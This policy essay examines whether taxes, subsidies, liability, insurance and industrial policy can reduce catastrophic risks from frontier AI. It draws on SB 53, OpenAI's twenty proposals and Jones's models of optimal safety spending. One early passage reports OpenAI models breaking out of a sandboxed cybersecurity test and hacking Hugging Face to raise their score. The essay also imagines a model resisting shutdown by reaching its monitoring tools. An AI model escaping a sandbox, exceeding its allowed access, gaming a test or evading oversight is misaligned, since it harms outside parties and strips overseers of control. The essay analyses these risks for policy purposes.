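# Can economic and industrial policy reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI?

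## What has been proposed, and which catastrophes is it meant to prevent?

Economic policy is government action through money and incentives, using taxes, subsidies, income support, insurance and liability (the duty to pay for harm one has caused). Industrial policy is deliberate government action to shape what an industry builds, how fast and under what conditions, through spending, purchasing, rules and partnerships with firms. Neither is new, and *Welcome to the Machine* (Crews, 2026), a critique from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, lists a $42 billion broadband programme and the federal stake in the chipmaker Intel among recent American examples. AI companies and legislators now propose using these tools to reduce the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. Whether the tools suit that purpose depends heavily on the type of catastrophe and its size.

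The proposals mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the frontier developers that make them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Laws need a more precise definition than "most capable". California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA's database of AI laws). Its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

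Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm. The term covers everything from an accident with about fifty casualties to human extinction.

### Three routes to a catastrophe

Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause harm, and the usual worries are cyberattacks and biological attacks. For example, someone with a grudge and a little knowledge of biology could use a model to get expertise that would otherwise take years of training. The attacker could then order DNA from a supplier that does not check what its customers buy, assemble a pathogen and release it, and the disease could spread before hospitals identify it. Policy could stop such an attack at several points, some of them outside the AI industry. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, endorses a California bill that would require gene-synthesis companies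 to follow federal screening standards. That would stop the DNA order even if the model had already helped the attacker.

Restricting the models themselves can also limit their beneficial uses. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* rejects both a world where any malicious individual can easily harm thousands or millions of people and one where individuals lack broad access to AI tools. These two aims conflict when the same model is useful to both a vaccine researcher and a poisoner.

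An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses methods, that its developers and users did not intend. Lehane points out that this requires neither consciousness nor malice. The early steps from misalignment towards catastrophe have already been documented. In July 2026, OpenAI's models were taking a cybersecurity test inside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate software from the outside world. Common Dreams reported that the models, seeking a higher score, found a way onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get at data there. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that several experts judged that the models appeared to have reached the danger level OpenAI's own policy calls "critical", at which the company had pledged to pause development.

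A more capable model with a bigger task and the same disregard for boundaries could get into the controls of a power grid, or into the tools its developers use to monitor it, leaving them unable to shut it down. Nobody has seen that happen. But the model that broke into another company was still trying to do well on a test, and it needed only the ability and an opportunity to do so.

Institutional disruption is damage to the working of labour markets, public finances, governments or democratic control as AI spreads. Firms replace workers with AI faster than those workers find other jobs. Income moves from wages to profits, and because governments rely on wage and payroll taxes, revenue falls just as more people need support. Digital Watch's *AI industrial policy questions control over power, wealth and governance* describes this mechanism and notes that labour markets have historically had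 decades to adjust. A small group that owns most of the productive machinery can then buy most of the political influence, and voters lose control of the state. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a post on a computer science blog, lists a "permanent underclass and overclass" among its catastrophic scenarios, along with bad actors using AI to turn democracies authoritarian.

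Unlike the other two routes, this one does not require any single event to go wrong. Each firm's decision to automate can be legal and sensible, and the damage comes from all those decisions combined.

### Three sizes of loss

California's legislators had to put numbers on the word "catastrophic". Under SB 53 it means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute to" death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

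- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The legislators left out harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

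Fifty-one serious injuries are enough to meet the bill's definition, even if nobody dies. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by California Assembly staff. A hacker who directs a model step by step through a cyberattack seems to fall outside the definition, because the clause on cyberattacks covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight. The definition also excludes institutional disruption, such as a tax base that shrinks over ten years, because that is not an incident.

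A disaster costing hundreds of billions of dollars would be far above the SB 53 threshold. It could be a cyberattack that knocks out payments or electricity across several countries, or an engineered disease that doctors contain only after a bad year. By comparison, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Calls for New Industrial Policy as Superintelligence Era Approaches* gives OpenAI's valuation as $852 billion, after a funding round of $122 billion. A loss at the SB 53 threshold would be about a tenth of one percent of that valuation. A loss of $300 billion would be more than a third of it, and about two and a half times the amount raised in that round. The company could not simply spend its valuation on damages, because a valuation is the price investors put on future profits, and it would fall sharply on the day the public learned what the company's model had done.

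Smaller developers run out of money much sooner. For a company that only just meets the law's revenue test, $1 billion is two years of revenue. Such a firm may already be judgment-proof at the legal threshold, meaning its assets are too small to pay for the harm, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it too little.

Extinction is another catastrophe under discussion, though some think it deserves little of the available attention. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) grants that very capable AI could pose extreme risks, but would put more urgent harms first because research resources are limited. The commentary also cited evidence that progress had slowed. That evidence has not held up well, since by September 2026 Lehane was reporting AI agents that perform some research tasks which would take skilled people several days. The argument for putting urgent harms first does not depend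 on a slowdown, but the commentary's case now rests more heavily on that argument.

A policy can work for a disaster of one size and fail for a larger one. A lawsuit over a $1 billion accident can compensate the victims and lead other firms to take more care. After a $300 billion accident, the firm responsible may have too little money to pay the damages, and after human extinction no one would be left to sue.

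Incident reporting has a different limit, which is that it relies on learning from incidents people survive. SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the authorities within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports help prevent extinction only to the extent that smaller failures resemble the one that would cause it. A policy can also be too drastic for the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. Halting all frontier development would be a disproportionate way to prevent an accident with fifty casualties, but it might be justified if the alternative were a real chance of human extinction.

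### OpenAI's twenty ideas

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists, over 13 pages, steps that governments and companies might take to prepare for superintelligence. OpenAI defines this as AI systems "capable of outperforming the smartest humans even when AI assists them", as quoted by The Decoder. OpenAI released the document on April 6, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI releases policy document focused on financial impacts and risks of AI* (2026). The proposal drew more than 400 responses in about two months.

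OpenAI calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said of them in Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026), "Some will be good. Some will be bad." The company also has money at stake, because it was preparing to list its shares, sells the product it wants everyone to have a right to, and needs the electricity it wants governments to help supply. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, therefore sees the document as marketing.

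OpenAI accepts that the case for leaving markets alone is strong in normal times, but argues that they are not enough when a technology's opportunities and risks exceed what existing institutions can manage. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, quotes at length the passages in which OpenAI cites industrialisation as a precedent. Electricity and mass production brought growth, but it took the reforms of the Progressive Era and the New Deal to add labour protections, safety standards and social safety nets. OpenAI expects the coming change to need more than those reforms, and sooner, because frontier systems have already gone from tasks that take people minutes to tasks that take hours.

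This argument is incomplete because it explains why institutions might lag but gives no reason to expect any particular measure to fix a particular failure. An economist would want to know which costs fall on outsiders and why the proposed tool would make the developer take them into account.

Crews objects that government intervened before markets could fail. Crews argues that federal agencies already fund, deploy and in some cases indemnify AI contractors, and that the old regulators of power, aviation and communications brought rigidity where the country needed adaptability. Crews is right about indemnity, since a firm that the state shields from losses has less reason to avoid them. But ending every subsidy and shield would not fully solve the problem, because a developer still could not pay for a pandemic that its model helped to start.

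The document has two parts. "Building an Open Economy" contains eleven ideas about work, income, access and infrastructure, and "Building a Resilient Society" contains nine about safety and oversight. OpenAI's newsletter lists all twenty in *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*. OpenAI does not sort the ideas by risk, and a few could fit more than one category.

| Idea | What it would do | Risk it bears on | Kind of measure |
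|---|---|---|---|
| **Open economy** | | | |
| Worker voice | Give workers formal input into how employers use AI | Institutional disruption | Economic: workplace rules |
| AI-first entrepreneurs | Help workers start AI-based businesses | Institutional disruption | Economic: business support |
| Right to AI | Make access and training affordable and widespread | Institutional disruption | Economic: public provision |
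| Modernize the tax base | Shift taxes towards capital and gains from AI | Institutional disruption | Economic: taxation |
| Public Wealth Fund | Give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth | Institutional disruption | Economic: public investment |
| Grid expansion | Build power infrastructure with private partners | None directly | Economic: infrastructure |
| Efficiency dividends | Turn productivity gains into better pay, benefits or shorter hours | Institutional disruption | Economic: labour incentives |
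| Adaptive safety nets | Expand support automatically when disruption passes a threshold | Institutional disruption | Economic: income support |
| Portable benefits | Let health care, pensions and training follow the worker | Institutional disruption | Economic: social insurance |
| Human-centered work | Expand jobs in care, education and community services | Institutional disruption | Economic: job creation |
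| Scientific discovery | Build a spread of AI-enabled laboratories | None directly | Economic: research funding |
| **Resilient society** | | | |
| Safety systems for emerging risks | Develop tools and markets for stopping misuse in cyber and biology | Misuse | Economic: research and market creation |
| AI trust stack | Let people verify AI outputs and actions | Misuse | Safety: technical standards |
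| Auditing regimes | Set standards and audit the riskiest models before and after release | Misuse, misalignment | Safety: rules |
| Containment playbooks | Plan the response to dangerous or uncontrolled systems | Misuse, misalignment | Safety: emergency planning |
| Mission-aligned governance | Build public-interest duties into AI companies | Misalignment, institutional disruption | Safety: corporate governance |
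| Guardrails for government use | Limit how the state deploys AI | Institutional disruption | Safety: limits on the state |
| Public input | Give the public a structured say in design and alignment | Misalignment, institutional disruption | Safety: governance |
| Incident reporting | Share failures, misuse and near misses with authorities | Misuse, misalignment | Safety: rules |
| International network | Link national AI institutes for evaluations and crises | Misuse, misalignment | Safety: international cooperation |

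Twelve of the twenty ideas are economic measures. Nine of them address institutional disruption, and one addresses misuse, through tools and markets for detecting and preventing it. The other two, grid expansion and the laboratories, address none of the three risks directly. The laboratories might one day produce a useful vaccine. More electricity would let developers train and run larger systems sooner, which is a drawback for anyone worried about the pace of development.

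The list includes no economic measures against misalignment. To address that risk, OpenAI proposes only rules, plans and ways of governing companies.

Audits count as industrial policy under OpenAI's broad definition, which Crews quotes as a government "toolbox" of research funding, workforce development, market-shaping tools and targeted regulation. Because the definition includes regulation, almost any safety rule qualifies. The label isn't dishonest, but it can mislead. A tax changes a developer's costs, whereas an audit does so only if the auditor can find the fault and somebody acts on it, so the success of taxes or subsidies elsewhere is no evidence that audits of AI will work. Some proposals do combine audits with economic policy. OpenAI, for example, wants governments to help create a network of auditors, which is market-building in the ordinary sense.

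The safety half is also narrower than the titles suggest. Audits before and after release would apply only to a small set of highly capable models that endanger national security. Nemitz (2026), a former European Commission official, points out in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'* that OpenAI wants to preserve "a vibrant ecosystem of less powerful systems" with lighter controls. Salvaggio adds that OpenAI would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that evaluates frontier models, and would have national security agencies help develop the auditing standards. Developers would be responsible for testing before release, but Salvaggio reads the proposal as passing much of the burden to the public afterward.

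How useful containment playbooks are depends on the size of the loss. OpenAI wants them for dangerous systems "once they have been released into the world", which assumes that the harm can still be contained and that someone is able to contain it. That is reasonable if a model has broken into a few companies, and a rehearsed plan could then save a good deal of money and perhaps lives. But the useful work has to happen before release if the system can resist its own shutdown.

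Few of the economic proposals looked close to becoming law in April. Axios judged that they would become viable only if disruption from AI grew severe enough to realign America's political coalitions. The safety proposals have moved faster. By September 2026 Lehane was asking Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, with common testing, independent assessment and clear incident-reporting rules. He also wanted shared standards for when development should slow or stop. The four commitments in his statement cover federal safety requirements, state bills, industry standards and international standards. The statement doesn't mention taxes, a wealth fund or worker benefits.

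## Why would AI companies spend too little on safety, and how much is prevention worth?

Economists usually start with externalities when they explain why markets alone might not make advanced AI safe enough. Externalities are the costs and benefits of an activity that fall on people other than those who decide on it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) sees "clearly huge externalities" in what AI labs do and tries to estimate the value of preventing the worst outcome.

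### Why a developer's best choice can differ from society's

Suppose a developer could spend $200 million on extra testing that would cut the chance of a $300 billion accident from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. The testing would prevent $1.5 billion of expected damage, so society would gain from it. But suppose the developer has only $30 billion to lose, which makes it judgment-proof for any damage beyond that. The testing would then reduce the developer's own expected loss by half a percent of $30 billion, or $150 million. That is less than the testing costs, so even a developer that isn't reckless could decide to skip it.

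The numbers are made up, but Anthropic has told investors something similar about its own business. In its S-1, the document a company files before first selling shares to the public, Anthropic warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

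The failure of one system can also cause damage far beyond that system. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) compares the economy to a chain, where breaking one link can do great damage. A model that is superhuman only at software could still help someone hack the financial system or a virology lab. Weak links also slow the benefits, because the tasks that AI cannot yet do limit growth. So some of the harm to outsiders could come before most of the gains.

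Many of the benefits of safety research go to outsiders. If a company works out how to tell when a model is hiding its aims and publishes the method, every rival can use it for free. Economists call such knowledge a public good, because one company's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude anyone. The company pays for all of the research but gets only a fraction of the benefit, so it does less than would be best for everyone. Keeping the method secret would make matters worse, because rivals' models would stay dangerous. Anthropic may have benefited its rivals in this way. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) is highly critical of the company but accepts that it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

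Testing also takes time, and a developer that waits while others release can lose customers, staff and investors. Jones calls this a prisoner's dilemma, where each side's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) quotes Jones describing a lab's reasoning: "Even if I slow down, whatever happens is going to happen." A lab that slows down while the others race loses its position and barely reduces the danger, and if the others slow down, it can win the market by racing. Each lab therefore races, even if all would prefer a slower pace.

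In October 2026, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly took the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow the frontier on its own and expected to lose to rivals unless it used AI to build better AI. But a month later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced that the company would, on its own, delay training its next model by at least six weeks. So competition does not rule out every sacrifice, though this one is fairly small.

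### Do reputation and customers already reward safety?

A developer can lose a lot from an accident well short of a catastrophe, as customers leave, good researchers quit and legislators draft bills. If small failures have the same causes as large ones, a company that works hard to avoid embarrassment will also prevent some disasters without government intervention. In the example above, another $50 million of expected lost business would make the testing break even for the developer.

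Some evidence supports this. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business aggressively. That makes safety a commercial asset, though not a reassuring one. Amodei says that the company held back its Mythos model for four months (Constantin, 2026, *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*). This is the company's own account, but four months without sales of the model is a real cost.

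A company can also legally bind itself to consider the interests of outsiders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a stated public purpose. This lets directors count harm to outsiders when they make decisions, but it doesn't specify how much weight that harm should get.

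These incentives work best for safety that customers can notice. A bank will pay for a model that does not leak its data. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model that makes a pandemic slightly less likely, because it would get only a tiny share of the benefit and would get it even if someone else paid. When Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, Mowshowitz gave mostly product-related reasons: users disliked several of its models, and a competitor's new one was impressive.

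The incentives also seem to affect some companies much more than others, which matters because one careless developer may be enough to cause a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic the highest overall grade in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Mistral came last, although it is based in the European Union, which the institute considers a leader in AI safety regulation. If reputation and fear of regulators were enough to make companies careful, the grades should be closer together.

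Governments can even punish companies for caution. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic told investors its views on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". President Trump had already told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Nolan reports that the courts have so far split over that label. Other firms might conclude that it is safer to say less about AI's dangers.

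Companies therefore have some market incentive to invest in safety, probably more than the simplest version of the theory implies. That incentive is weakest for preventing rare disasters that would mostly hurt people who have no dealings with the company.

### How much would prevention be worth?

Jones starts with a rough calculation. US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth 1% of that, or $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of GDP per person (about $86,000). Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 per person a year, or roughly 5% of GDP. The calculation counts only people alive today. It also values removing the whole risk, so a programme that removes a tenth of the risk is worth a tenth as much.

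The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost economic activity in response to Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Jones argues that if a 0.3% risk justified that, a 1% risk from AI could justify at least as much. Jones admits that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4% to be the right amount. Also, people who stayed at home were largely protecting themselves from a disease that was already killing people around them, whereas someone who pays for AI safety is mostly protecting others from something that has not happened. The lockdowns are therefore weak evidence of how much people would voluntarily pay for AI safety.

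The full model has one decision in it. For a period of about ten years, people divide their income between consumption and prevention. At the end of the period a single extinction risk either comes true or does not. The best division is the one where the last dollar does as much good in either use, and Jones rearranges that condition into:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

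Here s is the share of income that goes to prevention. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones tries deliberately low values: an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1%, and a remaining life worth 180 times a year's consumption. Their product is 1.8%, so s is just under 1.8% of GDP.

To go further, Jones needs an equation for how spending lowers the risk:

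δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

The risk with no spending is δ₀, and φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove. The first term is the risk that remains however much people spend. The second term is the removable risk, which shrinks as total spending Nx grows (N people each spending x), and α sets how fast it shrinks. Jones chooses α by assuming how much of the removable risk would be eliminated by spending a full year's GDP.

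| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP eliminates | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the risk comes true or passes | 10 | 5 to 20 |

At the baseline, spending one year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. A second year's GDP would bring it to 0.625%, and no amount would bring it below 0.5%.

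With these values, Jones finds that the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives best levels from 5.9%, if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5%, if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one. If better methods meant that spending a year's GDP eliminated 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the best level would fall to 12.5%, because removing most of that risk would take less money.

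Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing each assumption at random from the ranges in the table. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, which is the basis for the claim that spending 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios. In another 33% of the runs the best level was zero, either because the risk was tiny or because spending did little to reduce it. Only about 2% of runs fell in between. Under the baseline assumptions, making spending five times less effective lowers the best level to zero.

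The model's percentages look too high when checked against Jones's own simple calculation. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $135,000 per person. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The gap seems to arise because people give up consumption for ten years, but the equation treats this as one year's consumption while measuring the value of life in single years. If all ten years count in full, the first dollar spent in the baseline case buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is zero. The simulations use the same weighting, so the 65% is probably too high as well.

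Large spending can still be worthwhile if the danger is greater than 1%. Under the other baseline assumptions, the first dollar pays for itself once the initial risk is around 2.5%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimates of existential risk were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If those estimates are right, very large spending can be justified even without the weighting. If the risk is 1%, that would require methods that work better than the ones Jones assumes.

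### How much risk would people accept in exchange for growth?

Spending on prevention makes sense only if AI development goes ahead. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked whether it should. In his model, AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year but brings a one-time chance of killing everyone, and he calculates the largest chance that people should accept.

How much prevention is worth depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people who already have a lot. Economists measure this with a number called risk aversion. When it is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, however rich someone is. At 2 or 3, there is a limit to how good consumption can make life, and Americans are already fairly close to it.

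| Risk aversion | Largest acceptable extinction risk, growth only | Same, if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

More growth barely raises the risk that cautious people would accept. Even if AI made consumption infinite overnight, the acceptable risk would rise only to 7.1% at a risk aversion of 2, and to 2.6% at 3. Longer life raises it much more. In the last column, AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The model treats dying of cancer the same as dying in an AI catastrophe, so a large enough cut in ordinary deaths can make up for a substantial risk of extinction.

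Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. In Jones's model, a person with a risk aversion of 2 should refuse that gamble if the reward is growth, but accept it if the reward is a doubled lifespan. The right choice therefore depends largely on whether AI produces the cures needed to extend life. People will also disagree about whether to take the gamble. In slides from August 2025, Jones wonders whether entrepreneurs are not very risk averse, which would put them in the top row of the table while much of the public is further down. That would be another reason for a founder's choice to differ from society's, even if the founder bore a full share of the danger.

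The model's main weakness is that it offers only AI now or no AI at all. Jones notes that it leaves out safety investment and the option of waiting until the risk is lower. If waiting makes AI safer, the acceptable risk of going ahead today should be lower than the figures in the table, because a delay of a few years would only postpone the cures. Tom Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include the option of a pause, and corrected code from August 2025 shows that pausing is the best choice in some cases. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would consider the chance of extinction much worse, because extinction would leave nobody to recover.

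### How much do people spend on AI safety now?

One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post that applies Jones's results to current funding, estimates that actual spending is less than a thousandth of the optimum. The low end of its range for the optimum is $290 billion, which would put actual spending below $290 million a year. This figure is rough, but staff numbers suggest a similar scale for at least part of the field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted the equivalent of 500 full-time staff at 49 organisations doing non-technical work such as policy. Even at $400,000 each, they would cost $200 million a year.

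A better count may come from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, which in spring 2026 paid a contractor to try to list every organisation in the field with its staff and budget. The contractor describes the difficulties in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*. Some people hold posts at several organisations, some groups pass on money that others have already counted, and some groups work on pandemics or nuclear war as well as AI. The contractor was surprised to find that DeepSeek and xAI had almost no safety teams.

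Investment in AI itself is much larger. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) gives a worldwide forecast, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts private investment in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025. Spending 1% of GDP on safety would therefore slightly exceed all private investment in American AI that year.

Research budgets do not include all spending on safety. Jones's Covid figure was mostly lost output, and by the same logic the income a developer gives up by holding back a model counts as safety spending. A count of safety organisations would miss the income Anthropic gave up during its four months without sales of Mythos. Including such delays would narrow the gap, but they would have to be very long or very common to close it.

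Donations will probably grow. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, another forum post, models about $311 billion in assets that could eventually fund philanthropy, mostly the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI and the wealth of Anthropic's founders. Much of this cannot be spent before 2028, and its value depends on the success of the companies whose products create the risk. The post also discusses, without endorsing, an outside estimate that $6.84 billion a year would go to safety in the narrow sense. Even that would be only about 2% of $310 billion.

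The field probably could not use $310 billion immediately. *Safety Spending at Scale*, a largely machine-compiled reference page and so a weak source, suggests that up to about $10 billion a year, the main shortage is trained researchers. Beyond that, the limits are institutions, a lack of clear research directions and the difficulty of the problem. Jones's equation does not include these limits, so in it every extra dollar removes some risk, however fast the money comes in.

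Jones is more modest in the August 2025 slides, calling it straightforward to justify spending $100 billion, about a third of one percent of GDP. At $10 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so the $100 billion is well spent if it lowers the chance of losing them all by about 0.003 percentage points. That threshold is very low, and counting the rest of the world would lower it further. But nobody can measure such a small change in the probability of something that has never happened, so supporters of almost any programme can claim that it meets the threshold. A programme might even increase the danger, for example if research that makes models easier to control also makes them easier to sell and brings the next generation sooner.

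Jones's slides list "how effective is mitigation?" as the missing piece, and the model uses an assumed answer. For some programmes, a government could find at least part of the answer by experiment. For example, it could place fake orders for dangerous DNA before and after it pays for screening, and count how many suppliers fill them each time. There is no comparably direct test of whether a research grant has made a future superhuman system less likely to escape control.

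## Can liability and insurance make developers pay for the risks they create?

A firm that must pay for all the harm it causes has a financial reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent. Regulators don't have to identify those precautions in advance. This makes liability attractive for frontier AI, where developers know more about their models than any agency does and written rules go out of date within months.

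*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), a law article that uses frontier AI as its test case, sets out the conditions under which liability works perfectly: firms are rational and fully informed, the courts function as they should, and nothing else distorts the market. Each firm then spends on care until one more dollar would prevent less than a dollar of harm. The article also lists the ways real industries fall short of these conditions, starting with firms that are judgment-proof, meaning they can't pay the damages they owe. Trout is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a specialist AI insurer, and so has an interest in the answer. According to Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, the research predates that job and AIUC did not pay for it.

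### How much does a developer have to lose?

Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. Society's expected loss is $1 billion a year. The developer cannot pay more than $50 billion in damages, so its own expected loss is only $50 million a year. Now suppose a safeguard costing $200 million a year would halve the chance of the accident. It would cut society's expected loss by $500 million a year but the developer's by only $25 million, so the developer does not buy it.

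Larger damages awards would not help, because a judgment for $60 billion and one for $1 trillion would both take everything the developer has. The safeguard lowers the annual risk by 0.05 percentage points, so it pays for itself only if someone who controls the decision stands to lose at least $400 billion.

| Money at stake in the accident | Expected loss per year | Saved by the safeguard | Worth $200 million? |
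|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion (the developer alone) | $50 million | $25 million | No |
| $131 billion (a much richer developer) | $131 million | $65.5 million | No |
| $400 billion (eight developers with $50 billion each) | $400 million | $200 million | Breaks even |
| $1 trillion (the whole harm) | $1 billion | $500 million | Yes |

The second row roughly matches Anthropic's position. Mowshowitz reads its share-offering documents as showing $131 billion on hand and about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. So even one of the best-funded developers would have about a third of the money needed. If it collapsed, its suppliers would probably claim that money at the same time as the victims.

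### Would the developer be the one to pay?

The table assumes that a court would make the developer pay for the whole accident. American law does not settle whether it would, although the Trump administration relies heavily on liability law. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should also step in if models get out of hand. On October 9, 2026, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's new AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy "any and all harm", but did not specify the consequences for those that don't.

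Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability law may be too weak for the federal government to hold anyone accountable for what an AI agent does. Few precedents establish how careful a developer must be. Developers shape a model's behaviour in training, and customers shape it further by giving the model instructions and connecting it to other systems, so each can blame the other.

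This uncertainty weakens deterrence before anyone goes to court. If the hypothetical developer thinks it has a 50% chance of escaping responsibility, its expected loss falls from $50 million to $25 million, and the safeguard is worth only $12.5 million to it.

Contracts shift more of the cost from developers to their customers. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which limit its liability to a customer to what that customer paid in the previous twelve months. Anthropic and others offer comparable terms. The main exception is intellectual property, where the big providers promise to cover their customers. These contracts do not stop an injured bystander from suing the developer, but a customer who is sued instead may recover very little from the developer.

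Trout would settle liability in advance, and finds that insurance works best alongside no-fault liability, exclusive liability or both. Under no-fault liability, a victim has to show that the model caused the harm but not that anyone was careless. Under exclusive liability, the law names one party who pays, whoever else was involved. Either rule would make the developer's exposure clearer, but neither would enable a company worth $50 billion to pay damages above that amount.

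Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes a way around that limit in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026). Courts would award punitive damages for near misses, large enough to reflect the catastrophe that the developer's practices nearly caused. Suppose the invented developer has a 10% chance each year of a near miss, a hundred times its chance of the disaster. An award of $10 billion per near miss would cost it $1 billion a year on average, which equals society's expected loss, and a firm with $50 billion can pay an award of that size. If the safeguard also halves the chance of a near miss, it saves the developer $500 million a year on average, so the developer buys it.

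The proposal works only if near misses are fairly common. If they happen in only 1% of years, the award has to be $100 billion, and the developer is judgment-proof again. Courts would also have to estimate how close each incident came to disaster. And the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards should reach ten times the compensation. A $10 billion award would therefore usually require more than $1 billion of actual damage, and an incident that costly is hardly a near miss.

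### What can an insurer add?

Insurance could easily increase risk, because a firm that has passed its losses to an insurer has less reason to avoid them. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer does more to prevent accidents than the policy does to encourage them. Trout calls such a reduction a net regulatory effect. Everyone agrees that it sometimes happens, but they disagree about how often and under what conditions.

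If the law required the developer with $50 billion to buy another $350 billion of cover, a fair premium, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, would be 0.1% of that, or $350 million a year. The safeguard halves the risk, so it should cut the premium by $175 million. The developer would also save $25 million in its own expected losses, for a total of $200 million, just enough to cover the cost of the safeguard. But the premium will fall only if the insurer knows that the safeguard exists, judges that it works and lowers the price. If the premium stays the same whatever the developer does, the developer saves only $25 million, and the extra cover compensates victims without giving the developer any more reason to adopt the safeguard.

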